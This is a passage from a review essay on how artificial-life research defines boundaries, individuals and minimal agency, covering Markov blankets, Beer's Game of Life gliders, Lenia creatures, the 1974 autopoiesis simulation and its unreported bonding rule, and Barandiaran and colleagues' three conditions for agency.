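But infiltration still depends on what usually happens. If the outside variable never changed, it would carry no information, and infiltration would be zero even if the slightest push from outside would destroy the inside. One critic of Critch's definition raised this problem for a stable moving pattern in a cellular automaton. We think of the pattern as having a boundary because it would survive collisions, but its ability to survive them does not affect the score if none ever happen. The critic concluded that a definition of boundaries should refer to interventions, which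 are changes made to the system from outside.

The AI researcher Abram Demski had a different objection, which *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* explains with the example of a grasshopper. Suppose the variables of a model describe small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, but the regions at the grasshopper's surface after the hop depend on which way it went, so no fixed set follows it in both cases. A glider in the Game of Life has the same problem.

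Demski made the argument in November 2023 in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, but later added a note saying he no longer endorsed it and referring readers to a comment. Someone in the discussion replied that the definition requires only statistical independence, so the blanket could be made of variables such as "whatever is now at the grasshopper's surface". This works, but such variables are not part of the original causal diagram, so we can't use the diagram to tell inputs from outputs, as Critch's definition requires. Participants suggested recovering the distinction by building a second, coarser causal model whose interventions match those of the detailed one.

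### Blankets that move

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues (2022) doubt that blankets could reveal a physical boundary. In statistics, a blanket is part of a model and depends on the variables and arrows the modeller chose. They argue that writers on the free energy principle often mistake it for a feature of the world, such as a membrane. Friston's soup illustrates the objection, because its blanket depends on his decisions to count contacts over 256 seconds and to put eight particles on the inside. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, which supports the principle, also notes that a blanket need not coincide with an organism's physical boundary.

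Beck and Ramstead accept part of this. A blanket shows only that we can divide a system in two at that place, and almost any system has an enormous number of blankets. They therefore choose the blanket that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. They say the resulting labels have no special metaphysical status and are good if they help with prediction and compression.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm also lets blankets move. Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a blanket, because gas keeps streaming away from its surface, and critics later used flames as a counterexample to the theory. The algorithm labels every observed element at each moment as object, boundary or environment. An element's label can change over time, but it has to become boundary before it can change from environment to object. A few hidden variables summarize the behaviour of each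 group, and those for the object and environment can influence each other only through those for the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and reported the run that scored best on a measure of fit that penalizes complexity.

They tested it on four simulated systems.

- **Newton's cradle.** Five balls hang in a row, and when a ball at one end strikes the others, the ball at the far end swings out. An older method, which uses forces and fixed blankets, always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with balls joining the boundary briefly when they collided. In its second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and the moving balls were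 the object on one side and the environment on the other.
- **A burning fuse.** The data were fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 points along the fuse. In the best-scoring solutions, the burning zone was the object and its front and back edges were the boundary. The labels followed the flame as it moved and disappeared when it went out.
- **The Lorenz system.** A single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labelled it as the object near one lobe, as the environment near the other, and as the boundary in between.
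- **A simulated cell.** In Particle Lenia, particles attract or repel one another depending on distance, and in this example they form a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

Beck and Ramstead judge these results mainly by whether they agree with human intuition, which is a lenient standard. They consider both solutions for the cradle intuitive, although the resting balls are the environment in one and the boundary in the other. The Lorenz system has only one point, so the object and its environment never exist at the same time. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as one object changing its identity in a phase transition, but a critic could call it a plain failure. The simulated membrane likewise became a new object when it grew rotating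 arms, though most people would say it was the same membrane with a new shape.

The fuse is the best result, because critics had chosen a moving flame as a counterexample and the algorithm had to find it among 200 fixed points. Some runs failed by labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these solutions scored lower. Unexpectedly, the hidden variable for the environment followed the flame's position, while the object's own variable mostly reflected how much heat it was releasing.

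These demonstrations show that one can fit a model with a moving boundary to a flame. Beck and Ramstead claim that they settle the dispute about flames empirically, but the algorithm assumes that the object and the environment interact only through a boundary, so its results cannot show otherwise. One could test this assumption by fitting an equally flexible model that lets the two interact directly and checking which model predicts new data better. The present algorithm is not ready for such a test, since Beck and Ramstead warn against relying on it for prediction. It treats all nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new observations its labels soon become uniformly random.

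## Individuals in cellular automata: the glider and its relatives

A fixed Markov blanket cannot follow a glider across the Game of Life because the glider keeps moving onto new cells, yet anyone watching the grid sees one moving object. A contributor to the newsletter The Observer (1993) asked what the boundary and organization of the block, the blinker and the glider are. The block is a two-by-two square that never changes, so we could identify it with its four cells. The blinker is a row of three cells that keeps turning in place, and we could identify it with the five cells it uses, but the glider needs a different answer.

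In one of its phases, the glider has five live cells in a three-by-three square: the middle cell of the top row, the right cell of the middle row and the whole bottom row. The top cell and the bottom-left cell have only one live neighbour each, so they die at the next step. The left cell of the middle row and the cell just below the middle of the bottom row have three live neighbours each, so they come to life. The other three live cells survive. Two cells die and two are born at every step, and after four steps the original shape reappears one cell down and one to the right. None of the original five cells has stayed alive throughout, though one has died and come back to life.

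*Emergence Explained* calls gliders epiphenomena, because the rules only turn single cells on and off and contain no instructions for making a glider. A glider may then not be an individual at all. The paper is right about the rules, but we can still ask whether we can predict anything by describing the grid in terms of gliders.

### Five live cells and seventeen dead ones

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has studied this question for two decades. His *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) started from autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces the components and boundary that make it up. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) defines a glider as a three-by-three pattern that recurs every four steps, shifted by one cell horizontally and one vertically. Beer checked all 512 possible patterns and found 16 that fit this definition. They are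 rotations and reflections of two forms, the wedge (the shape described above) and the rocket (the shape the wedge takes one step later).

The live cells make the right transitions only if every other cell that touches them is dead. Beer counts these 17 dead cells as part of the glider, which therefore has 22 cells, and treats them as its boundary. This boundary, unlike a biological cell's membrane, can overlap with another glider's. Beer found pairs of gliders that fly side by side indefinitely while sharing some of their dead cells.

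We also need a rule for when a glider is the same one as before. In 2020, Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, counted a glider as a continuation of an earlier one if it lies entirely among the cells that the earlier one could have influenced in the meantime. He used this rule to follow gliders on grids that start at random. If each cell is alive with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell at the start is

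16 p⁵ (1 − p)¹⁷,

since there are 16 configurations, each with 5 live and 17 dead cells. The formula is largest at p = 5/22, where a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains about 1.2 gliders by chance. Almost all of them are destroyed in the first step, and nearly every glider present after it is new. Without a rule for sameness, we could not tell such a turnover from a few gliders persisting.

### Every possible neighbourhood

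The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term "cognitive domain" for the set of all encounters that a living system can survive. Beer could list this set completely for one step of a glider's life. The glider touches 24 other cells, each of which can be alive or dead, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. He placed both forms of the glider in each of these, left the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later.

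Only 93,788 of the surroundings are survivable. The wedge survives 72,440 of them and the rocket 22,496, including 1,148 that both survive. Beer sorted them into six classes by their effect and named each class after a colour.

| Class | Form affected | Number of surroundings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Normal next step |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Stays a wedge and keeps its direction |
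| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Becomes a rocket, reverses and switches handedness |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Becomes a rocket, reverses and keeps its handedness |
| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Normal next step |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Stays a rocket and turns by 90 degrees |

Beer describes the classes as the only distinctions a glider can make about its surroundings, since two surroundings in the same class leave it in the same state. The classes don't match anything a person would think of as food or danger, but he could derive each one from the rules. A brown transition, for example, requires one particular cell to be alive, six to be dead, and six others to form one of four patterns. The remaining eleven can take any values, so 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 surroundings produce this transition.

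This enumeration could not have counted against Beer's definition, because whatever the glider survived would have been its cognitive domain. It did count against his hope of seeing gliders in the model influence one another, as Maturana and Varela's account of communication requires. Every change from a glider's normal sequence needs live cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one. Two gliders alone on a grid therefore either leave each other unaffected or destroy at least one of the pair. Beer got two gliders to redirect each other only by adding other live cells around them.

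Of the surroundings Beer counted, 99.57% destroy a wedge and 99.87% destroy a rocket. These percentages don't measure a glider's chance of dying, because they give every arrangement equal weight, which means half of the 24 neighbouring cells are alive on average. In his 2020 study, most grids eventually settled to a live-cell density of about 0.029. If live cells were scattered independently at that density, all 24 neighbouring cells would be dead about half the time.

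Surviving one step doesn't guarantee a long life. The wedge could survive the first step from 72,440 starts, but when Beer let the surroundings evolve naturally, only 4,458 of these kept it alive for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. After the second step, every surviving wedge moved exactly as it would on an empty grid. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) worked out all possible glider lives on sufficiently small grids. *Resilient Life* (2020) subjected many other patterns to various disturbances and found that resilience is rare among them too.

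The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis distinguishes only survival from death, while an organism can also do better or worse. Beer replies that an encounter can leave a glider in a state that survives more or fewer later encounters. The glider's wedge form survives three times as many surroundings as its rocket form. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two whatever lies ahead of it, so it is hard to see how the difference could guide its behavior.

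### Deriving the same graph from the parts

Ten years later, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, tried to obtain the cognitive domain without testing every neighbourhood. They broke the glider down into processes, each of which takes a cell and its eight neighbours and produces the cell's next state. A link connects one process to another that its product helps to trigger. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, and is closed apart from 32 processes that produce cells the glider leaves behind.

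The network contains no coordinates, but each process fixes the relative positions of its nine cells, so an algorithm can fit the processes together. They form 16 groups, one for each glider configuration. When Beer and colleagues merged all the links between each pair of groups into one, they obtained exactly the transition graph that the 2014 enumeration had produced.

Comparing the graphs tested the derivation, because they would have differed if the network had omitted a process that mattered. The comparison did not test whether the glider is an individual, since both methods assume the same 22 cells and rules.

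Beer and colleagues then included the next ring of 32 cells, because a moving glider's new boundary depends partly on them. The glider and the two rings have 78 cells, which can be arranged in 2⁷⁸, or about 3.0 × 10²³, ways. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these arrangements have a glider at the centre, and the glider survives the next step in about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of those, or one in 786. In the 2014 counts, the average for the two forms was higher, at one in 353, presumably because the outer ring was always empty.

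The glider does not sense the outer ring, so it lacks access to some of what determines whether it will live. Beer and colleagues also accept that their line between life and death depends partly on the observer. They count any disruption of the glider's organization as death, and their numbers would have been different if they had counted a glider that re-formed immediately afterwards as the same individual. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

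### Patterns that hang together

Beer starts with a pattern that people already recognize. Martin Biehl, a co-author of the critique of Friston's free energy lemma, looked with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani for a definition that could pick out individuals without such help. Their 2016 paper *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation in dynamical systems* proposes integrated spatiotemporal patterns. A pattern x here is a set of cells at chosen times together with their values. We split it into parts x₁, …, x_k in every possible way, and calculate

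ι(x) = min over all splits of log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(x_k)) ].

The pattern is integrated if ι is positive, meaning that its parts occur together more often than they would by chance, however we divide it. It can include different cells at different times, so it can follow a glider, or a grasshopper that could have hopped the other way.

In a 2017 paper, the three researchers calculated ι for very small systems. The simplest has two bits that start at random and never change, observed at three moments. One bit's history has probability 1/2, but when it is split in two, the probabilities of the parts multiply to 1/4, so ι is 1 bit. The joint history of both bits has probability 1/4, which is also the product of their separate probabilities, so ι is 0. These results match what a person would want, which is to count two persisting things rather than one. But a bit's values at only the first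 and last moments also have an ι of 1 bit. Several versions of each object therefore satisfy the definition, some with gaps in time.

In the Game of Life, the integration measure ι also finds patterns that nobody would call individuals. One example is overcrowding, where a cell has four live neighbours and is dead one step later. Suppose every cell starts alive or dead with equal probability. Without any information about its neighbours, the cell will be dead at the next step with probability 0.73. If three particular neighbours are alive, the probability rises to 31/32, since the cell can then be alive only if the other five are all dead. A fourth live neighbour makes death certain. The split with the lowest score separates this fourth neighbour from the rest of the pattern, which gives ι = log₂(32/31), or about 0.05 bits. Since this is above zero, the pattern counts as integrated.

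Biehl and his colleagues could reply that integration is only meant as a building block for a definition of agents, and that many integrated patterns will be lifeless. In that case the example is not a counterexample, but they still need a way to tell individuals from episodes. Testing the definition on a glider also takes a lot of computation. The six variables in the two-bit system can be split in 203 ways, while the glider's 22 cells at a single step can be split in about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways.

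### Information carried into the future

*The information theory of individuality*, published in 2020 by David Krakauer and colleagues, treats an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. We divide the world into a system S and its environment E, write S′ for the system one step later, and calculate three quantities:

- organismal individuality, I(S; S′), which is what the system's present state reveals about its next one;
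- colonial individuality, I(S; S′ | E), which is what it reveals to someone who already knows the environment;
- environmentally driven individuality, I(E; S′ | S), which is what the environment adds to knowledge of the system.

We can compute these for a system of one bit and an environment of one bit, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| System | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
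| A stored bit that never changes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A weathervane that copies the wind | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A lamp that switches whenever someone presses a button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The measures separate three kinds of dependence, but a person would hardly pick out any of the three systems as an individual. Krakauer and colleagues treat individuality as a matter of degree, so they can accept low-grade individuals everywhere. But these are perfect scores for a one-bit system.

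In the Game of Life, the results depend on what we use as S. If S is a fixed square of cells, the glider soon leaves it. If S is the glider's configuration on an empty grid, with all 16 configurations equally likely, its present state determines its next one and it carries 4 bits forward. A block has only one configuration, so it carries 0 bits, even though it is far more durable than a glider. If we count position as part of the block's state, a block that could be anywhere on a 100-by-100 grid carries 13.3 bits. The score therefore depends on how many alternatives we allow as much as on how well the pattern persists.

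### Searching for creatures in Lenia

A glider survives few disturbances, and its cells have only two values. Bert Chan's Lenia is a continuous relative of the Game of Life, in which a cell can have any value from 0 to 1 and responds to a wide circular neighbourhood. Each cell first calculates U, a weighted average of the values around it. A growth function G turns this into an increase or decrease:

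new value = old value + Δt × G(U),

where Δt is the size of the time step, and values that leave the range from 0 to 1 go back to its nearest end. Some versions of G support smooth, rounded patterns that travel across the grid, which researchers call creatures.

Beer and colleagues don't yet know how to apply their derivation to Lenia, because a continuous creature has no finite list of processes. Gaul's thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends the theory to automata with larger neighbourhoods and to RealLife, a continuous automaton.

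In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), Gautier Hamon and colleagues counted a pattern as having sensorimotor agency if it moves, keeps its body together and reacts coherently to obstacles. Such patterns are rare, so the researchers automated the search. Their program repeatedly chose a target position, took the earlier attempt that had come closest to it, and adjusted that attempt's rule and starting pattern by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each reduce the remaining error. The targets became harder over time. Obstacles were regions where nothing could grow, so a pattern could detect one only through damage to its body.

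The search found creatures in Lenia that could travel among obstacles and recover their shape after collisions. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the search selected for these abilities. Better evidence comes from tests under conditions absent from the search, including changes of scale, cells that update at random times and new kinds of disturbance. The creatures could have failed these tests, but many were still robust. The tests show that patterns meeting the definition exist in Lenia, but they could not have shown that the definition was wrong.

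### Creatures with blind spots

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four creatures from Chan's catalogue that nobody had selected for avoidance. They hid parts of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them, and started each creature in ten such environments facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, which the researchers call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, while the fourth usually died. The Orbium was the best at turning away, and did so before its body reached the region. Another creature skirted the edges, and a third sometimes collapsed into a different shape and moved off in the opposite direction.

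To decide whether a creature had survived, Cool and colleagues sorted its cell values by size and compared the list with a typical one for its kind. They used 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed creature to set a limit on how much the lists could differ. The list leaves out where the cells are, so scrambling a creature's body would not change it. The researchers acknowledge that different shapes can produce the same list, but report that the comparison reliably distinguishes a creature from an empty grid, an explosion or a change into something else.

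The name "fear of the unknown" may be misleading. A cell near a hidden region calculates its average from only the visible part of its neighbourhood. Suppose half the neighbourhood is hidden and empty, and the visible half has an average value of 0.2. The true average is 0.1, but the cell uses 0.2, as if the hidden half contained as much matter as the visible half. The creature may be reacting to matter that isn't there rather than to missing information. Putting real matter of the same density in the region would test this.

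Cool and colleagues then placed a small blind spot, three cells by three, at each point of each creature's body. A blind spot on the right made the creature turn left, and one on the left made it turn right. The creatures could have turned toward the blind spots instead, and this result is better evidence of avoidance than the journeys, where a creature that turned toward a hidden region might have died early. The blind spots that caused the largest turns lay next to those that were fatal. No creature made a large turn and recovered quickly with little distortion, although many slow, distorted recoveries involved hardly any turn.

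### Attractors and goals

Cool and colleagues explain these results in terms of an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into. A creature's attractor contains its normal shape in every position and orientation. The basin of attraction contains all the distorted shapes from which it recovers. A mild disturbance leaves the creature well inside the basin, and it soon returns to its old shape and roughly its old heading. A stronger one takes it near the edge of the basin, where it may recover facing another way. A still stronger one destroys it.

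On this account, avoidance requires that a creature can change its heading while remaining the same creature, and that a disturbance actually changes its heading. The fourth creature can change its heading, but disturbances rarely make it do so because most blind spots at its front are fatal. The researchers add that whether a creature turns away from danger or toward it is a separate fact about its dynamics.

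Cool and colleagues also ask whether the shape of the basin could provide a general measure of goal-directedness. Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin. He also required the system to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, to exclude a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Lenia has no quantity that plays the role of energy, so this requirement excludes its creatures too. Cool and colleagues would rather drop the requirement and place the ball, the creatures and people on one scale, by the complexity of their attractors and basins. A creature's goal would then perhaps be to persist in its recognizable form. In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed using Bayesian inference to attribute preferences to patterns in cellular automata, though his formula can't be computed directly.

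The two properties behind avoidance do not distinguish a creature from a ball. A ball in a long, level trough has both, because it can rest anywhere along the bottom and a slanting push leaves it in a different place. Cool and colleagues could accept this and give the ball a low score. But they leave open whether basins alone are enough for a measure, and they offer no formula, so nobody can yet calculate how much lower the ball would score than the Orbium.

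## Autopoiesis: the simulated cell that needed an unreported rule

Beer started with a familiar pattern, the glider, and asked whether it fitted the definition of autopoiesis. Thirty years earlier, Maturana and Varela had built a simulated cell to fit that definition. *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer's introduction to their paper, explains that scientists usually define life by its ingredients, such as particular molecules, or by its characteristics, such as growth and self-replication. Maturana and Varela defined it by its organization, as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. Their definition doesn't mention reproduction or evolution, because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

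*Autopoiesis* (1974), by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presents the definition and a computer simulation of a minimal case. The simulation was one of the earliest built to support a definition of living organization. Its published description left out a rule that the simulated cell needs, and the omission became known only in 1997.

### How the cell repairs itself

The simulation runs on a square grid. A square can be empty or hold a substrate particle (the raw material), a catalyst, or a link (the building material of the membrane). Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the reactions as equations, with S for substrate, K for catalyst and L for link:

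- **Composition:** K + 2S → K + L. A catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link and stays unchanged.
- **Concatenation:** Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. A link joins a chain of n links. Each link can have at most two bonds.
- **Disintegration:** L → 2S. A link falls apart into two substrate particles and loses its bonds.

Particles wander at random, but links stop moving once they bond. Substrate can pass through a chain of links, while catalysts and free links cannot.

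Battle follows one run of a program based on the original. The first link appears at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. At step 8, one link cannot bond with the link directly below it, because the rules allow only obtuse angles between bonds. The lower link disintegrates by step 16, and the remaining links then close the chain around the catalyst. Under this rule, a closed chain needs at least eight links, which surround a two-by-two-square space.

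The catalyst inside keeps turning incoming substrate into links, which cannot leave the cell. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, a spare link will probably drift into the gap and bond with the links on either side. Varela, Maturana and Uribe took this to be a minimal case of autopoiesis, since the cell replaces its links and changes its shape but remains a cell.

### The rule in the old code

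In the 1990s, Barry McMullin of Dublin City University set out to rebuild the model in Swarm, a system for programming simulations. In *Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), he checked whether the published algorithm was consistent with itself and with the published results, and found significant discrepancies. Varela allowed him to print some of the old FORTRAN code, which contained an interaction missing from every earlier description of the model.

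McMullin and Varela (1997) then reported that the rebuilt cell could not maintain itself without this interaction, which they called chain-based bond inhibition. The missing rule prevents links from bonding when they are next to a link that already has two bonds. Spare links can bond with one another as well as with the membrane, so without the rule, those inside the cell would soon join up and stop moving, leaving none free to reach a gap.

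The exact wording of the rule matters. Von Kamp (2002) says in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a thesis that McMullin supervised, that two links cannot bond if either has a doubly bonded neighbour. Taken literally, this would also prevent repair, because the link at each end of a broken membrane is still attached to a doubly bonded link. Nor could any chain grow beyond four links.

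The rule works if it depends only on the free link's neighbours. In the smallest cell, each of the four squares inside touches four doubly bonded links, counting diagonals, so free links there cannot bond. When a membrane link disintegrates, the links on either side of the gap lose one bond each, and no other membrane links touch the gap. A free link that moves into the gap can therefore bond with both ends, while free links elsewhere in the cell still cannot bond.

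McMullin and Varela used the case to argue that researchers should publish complete software models as well as summaries of their results. The case supports them, but it also shows why someone has to try to rebuild a model. The rule was in the code, but nobody described it until McMullin worked through the published algorithm. Without the code, he might have concluded that something was missing and never learned what it was. The code came from an early version of the model, so it can't confirm which program produced the published figures. The original team could also have taken the simpler precaution of switching off each rule in turn to see whether the cell still repaired itself.

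### Does the cell fit its definition?

The need for an unreported rule shows that the published account of the model is wrong, as is its implied claim that the listed reactions are enough for repair. This doesn't refute the definition of autopoiesis, which doesn't specify particular reactions. The simulation is weaker evidence that autopoiesis arises easily, though, because the cell works only with a special rule that keeps its repair material from bonding too early.

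A more direct test of the definition is whether the cell satisfies it once the rule is in place. The 1974 paper gives a six-point key for recognizing an autopoietic system. The system must have an identifiable boundary, consist of distinct components and work mechanically. The boundary must form through interactions among its own components. The system must produce the boundary's components and all its other components, except permanent ones it needs to produce the rest.

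Von Kamp argues that the cell is not autopoietic, for two reasons. First, the ends of a broken membrane do not interact, so the cell has no boundary until a new link closes the gap. By this reasoning, the old cell ceases to exist when the membrane breaks, and the repair creates a new one. Second, nothing in the cell produces the catalyst. The key's exception allows this, but the exception does not appear in Maturana and Varela's longer essay of 1973, and von Kamp concludes that they introduced it to accommodate the simulation. If so, they changed the definition to admit a favoured example, which is the reverse of Lakatos's monster-barring.

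The objection about gaps is the weaker of the two. Von Kamp admits that it is a very conservative reading, and it would mean that no cell could repair a hole in its membrane. The objection about the catalyst is harder to answer, because the catalyst makes all the links and a cell that lost it could not make another.

McMullin also came to doubt that the cell was autopoietic. In 1997 he and Varela had written that their model exhibited autopoietic organization. Three years later, he tentatively suggested that a boundary should be able to keep a network separate from another network with the same organization. But two of the simulated cells placed side by side would tend to merge if they lasted long enough.

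In Milan Zeleny's version of the model from the 1970s, the membrane repeatedly broke and closed again. Zeleny interpreted this as a natural rhythm and claimed that all living systems, including societies, depend on such rhythms. Under that interpretation, a membrane's failure to stay closed is not evidence against the model or the theory behind it.

### Cells that make their own catalyst

Von Kamp corrected both faults in an extended version of the program. Catalysts now make more catalysts out of links, and free links can join the membrane before it breaks. These cells also grow and divide. Von Kamp considers them autopoietic, but not when he switches off catalyst production.

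He also applied the definition to models by other researchers. Some of these simulate micelles, which are small clusters of soap-like molecules.

| Model | Does it make its own components? | Does it have a boundary in space? | Von Kamp's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1974 cell | Not the catalyst | Yes, but it breaks | Not autopoietic |
| The extended cell | Yes | Yes | Autopoietic |
| Cells that form because their particles repel one another | Yes | Yes | Autopoietic |
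| Micelles that help to make new micelle molecules | Yes | Yes | Autopoietic |
| Micelles that assemble from ready-made molecules | No | Yes | Not autopoietic |
| Formulas that produce one another | Yes | No, the model has no space | Not autopoietic |

The fourth verdict is the least certain, because the molecules in those micelles never decay, so nothing needs repair. Von Kamp argues that reproduction is enough, since reproduction also makes the components repeatedly. He needed many such interpretations to reach his verdicts, and found no clear statement of which relations make up the autopoietic organization. He eventually concluded that the concept was too ambiguous to guide research, and preferred to start from theories about networks of molecules or formulas that produce one another. Those theories cover less of how a system separates itself from its surroundings, which von Kamp thought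 was the useful part of autopoiesis.

McMullin's 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, is more favourable. It describes the idea as very fruitful and traces it to John von Neumann's work on automata that reproduce and evolve. Among the open problems it lists is how fine-grained and coarse-grained models relate to each other and to laboratory chemistry.

Later models have more realistic physics or chemistry. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) studied how reactions inside a simple cell could become coupled to the movement of substances across its membrane. Wang, Doursat and Bourgine (2014), in *A Hybrid Off/On-Lattice Model of Emergence and Maintenance Autopoiesis*, let free molecules move continuously but arranged membrane molecules in a regular pattern. In *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023), particles clump together into curved pieces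 that close into hollow vesicles, some with a catalyst inside. A second simulation begins with a complete vesicle near a source of raw material, which can cross the membrane by design. This vesicle grows, repairs itself and reproduces. Starting with a complete vesicle makes maintenance easier to study, but tests it separately from formation.

Battle's own model shows how a modeller can build the result into a model. He simulated the 1974 reactions with particles that move and collide freely. Over half an hour, the number of links averaged 12.46 with bonding on and 17.56 with it off. He attributes the difference to the membrane, which limits how much substrate reaches the catalyst.

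Battle then wrote simplified equations to find out whether the cell keeps its number of links steady. The number settled at about 6.6, whatever the initial amount of substrate. Battle interprets this stability as a goal that the system sets for itself.

We can reproduce the figure of 6.6 by assuming that substrate enters the cell at a rate of 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of links, however much substrate there is outside. Links disintegrate at a rate of 0.01L, and each replacement uses two substrate particles, so L settles where

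1/(L + 1) = 0.02L,

which gives L ≈ 6.6. The amount of substrate outside does not appear in this equation, so changing it could not have had any effect. If we let the flow depend on the difference between the amounts outside and inside, as in ordinary diffusion, L settles at about 9.9 when the simulation starts with 50 substrate particles and at about 23 when it starts with 100. The stability came from the equation that Battle chose for the membrane.

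### Simulated cells and living ones

Maturana and Varela equate life with autopoiesis in physical space, so by their account even a simulated cell without any of these faults would not be alive. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, accepts this and argues that the connections within a program are logical, not physical. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* also concludes that the concept allows for artificial life made of biochemicals but rules out strong artificial life, the view that a program can itself be alive.

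Von Kamp thinks a simulated cell can be autopoietic without being alive, because the definition of autopoiesis does not depend on what the components are made of. Battle calls his own model "simulated autopoiesis", and elsewhere he counts only systems that physically produce themselves as alive.

The dispute is over what "production" means, and Silverman and Bullock's distinction between artificial light and artificial flavouring applies to it. If autopoiesis is a pattern of relations among processes, a program can contain a real case of it, just as the three-cell corridor is a real MDP. But if production means making something, a program that changes a square's label from S to L has produced nothing, and the cell only depicts autopoiesis. The theorist Howard Pattee, whom von Kamp quotes, argued that we cannot decide by evidence or logic whether a computer realizes life, because the answer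 depends on how much abstraction we accept.

Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, says that one purpose of artificial life is to settle competing claims about life by building artificial living things. If autopoiesis is a pattern of relations, a working program is enough to prove that an autopoietic system is possible. Otherwise, somebody has to build one out of matter.

Chemists had already come close to autopoiesis in the early 1990s with micelles that reproduce in the laboratory. In one system, permanganate in the water reacts with octanol at the micelle's surface to make octanoate, the main material of the boundary. The micelle grows until it becomes unstable and divides. In another system, enzymes inside the micelle make the boundary material, but the micelle doesn't make the enzymes. Von Kamp's objection to the permanent catalyst therefore applies to this second system as much as to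 the simulated cell of 1974.

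## Minimal agency in artificial life: three conditions and rival measures

The simulated cell of 1974 repairs its membrane, but it never goes anywhere or acts on its surroundings. A theory of how a system maintains itself doesn't specify when that system acts. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the same tradition and add what they think an agent needs. They object that most earlier definitions use words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does.

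### Three conditions

Their first condition is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so. If it needed an observer, that observer would need another observer to distinguish it, and so on without end. A robot counts as one thing because its builders bolted the parts together and find the whole useful, whereas a living cell makes itself one thing by continually producing its own parts and boundary. More generally, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated.

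The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. This is hard to state precisely. We could say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. We could look for changes in the agent that precede and predict changes in the environment, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use a weaker idea, that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and the environment interact:

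dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the agent's state, E is the environment's, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent alone changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time T. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity causes nearly all of the motion after that.

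The third condition, normativity, requires the agent to regulate the interaction by a norm of its own that it can fail to meet. For example, a bacterium can fail to reach food it needs to stay alive, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow its orbit. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
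| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium that swims toward food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The container sets the limits of the gas, osmosis happens without any contribution from the cell's organization, and the mother does the warming. The tremor comes from the person's own body but serves no norm. This judgment applies only to the tremor, since a system can be an agent in one interaction and not in another.

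The kitten and the tremor show why asymmetry and normativity are separate conditions. No case fails individuality alone, so we could delete that column without changing any verdict. This is consistent with the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, who treat individuality as a precondition for the other two. They also claim that the three conditions together are sufficient, because they find it very difficult to imagine a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is weak support, and they accept that modelling results may force them to revise the definition.

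### A protocell that can fail by degrees

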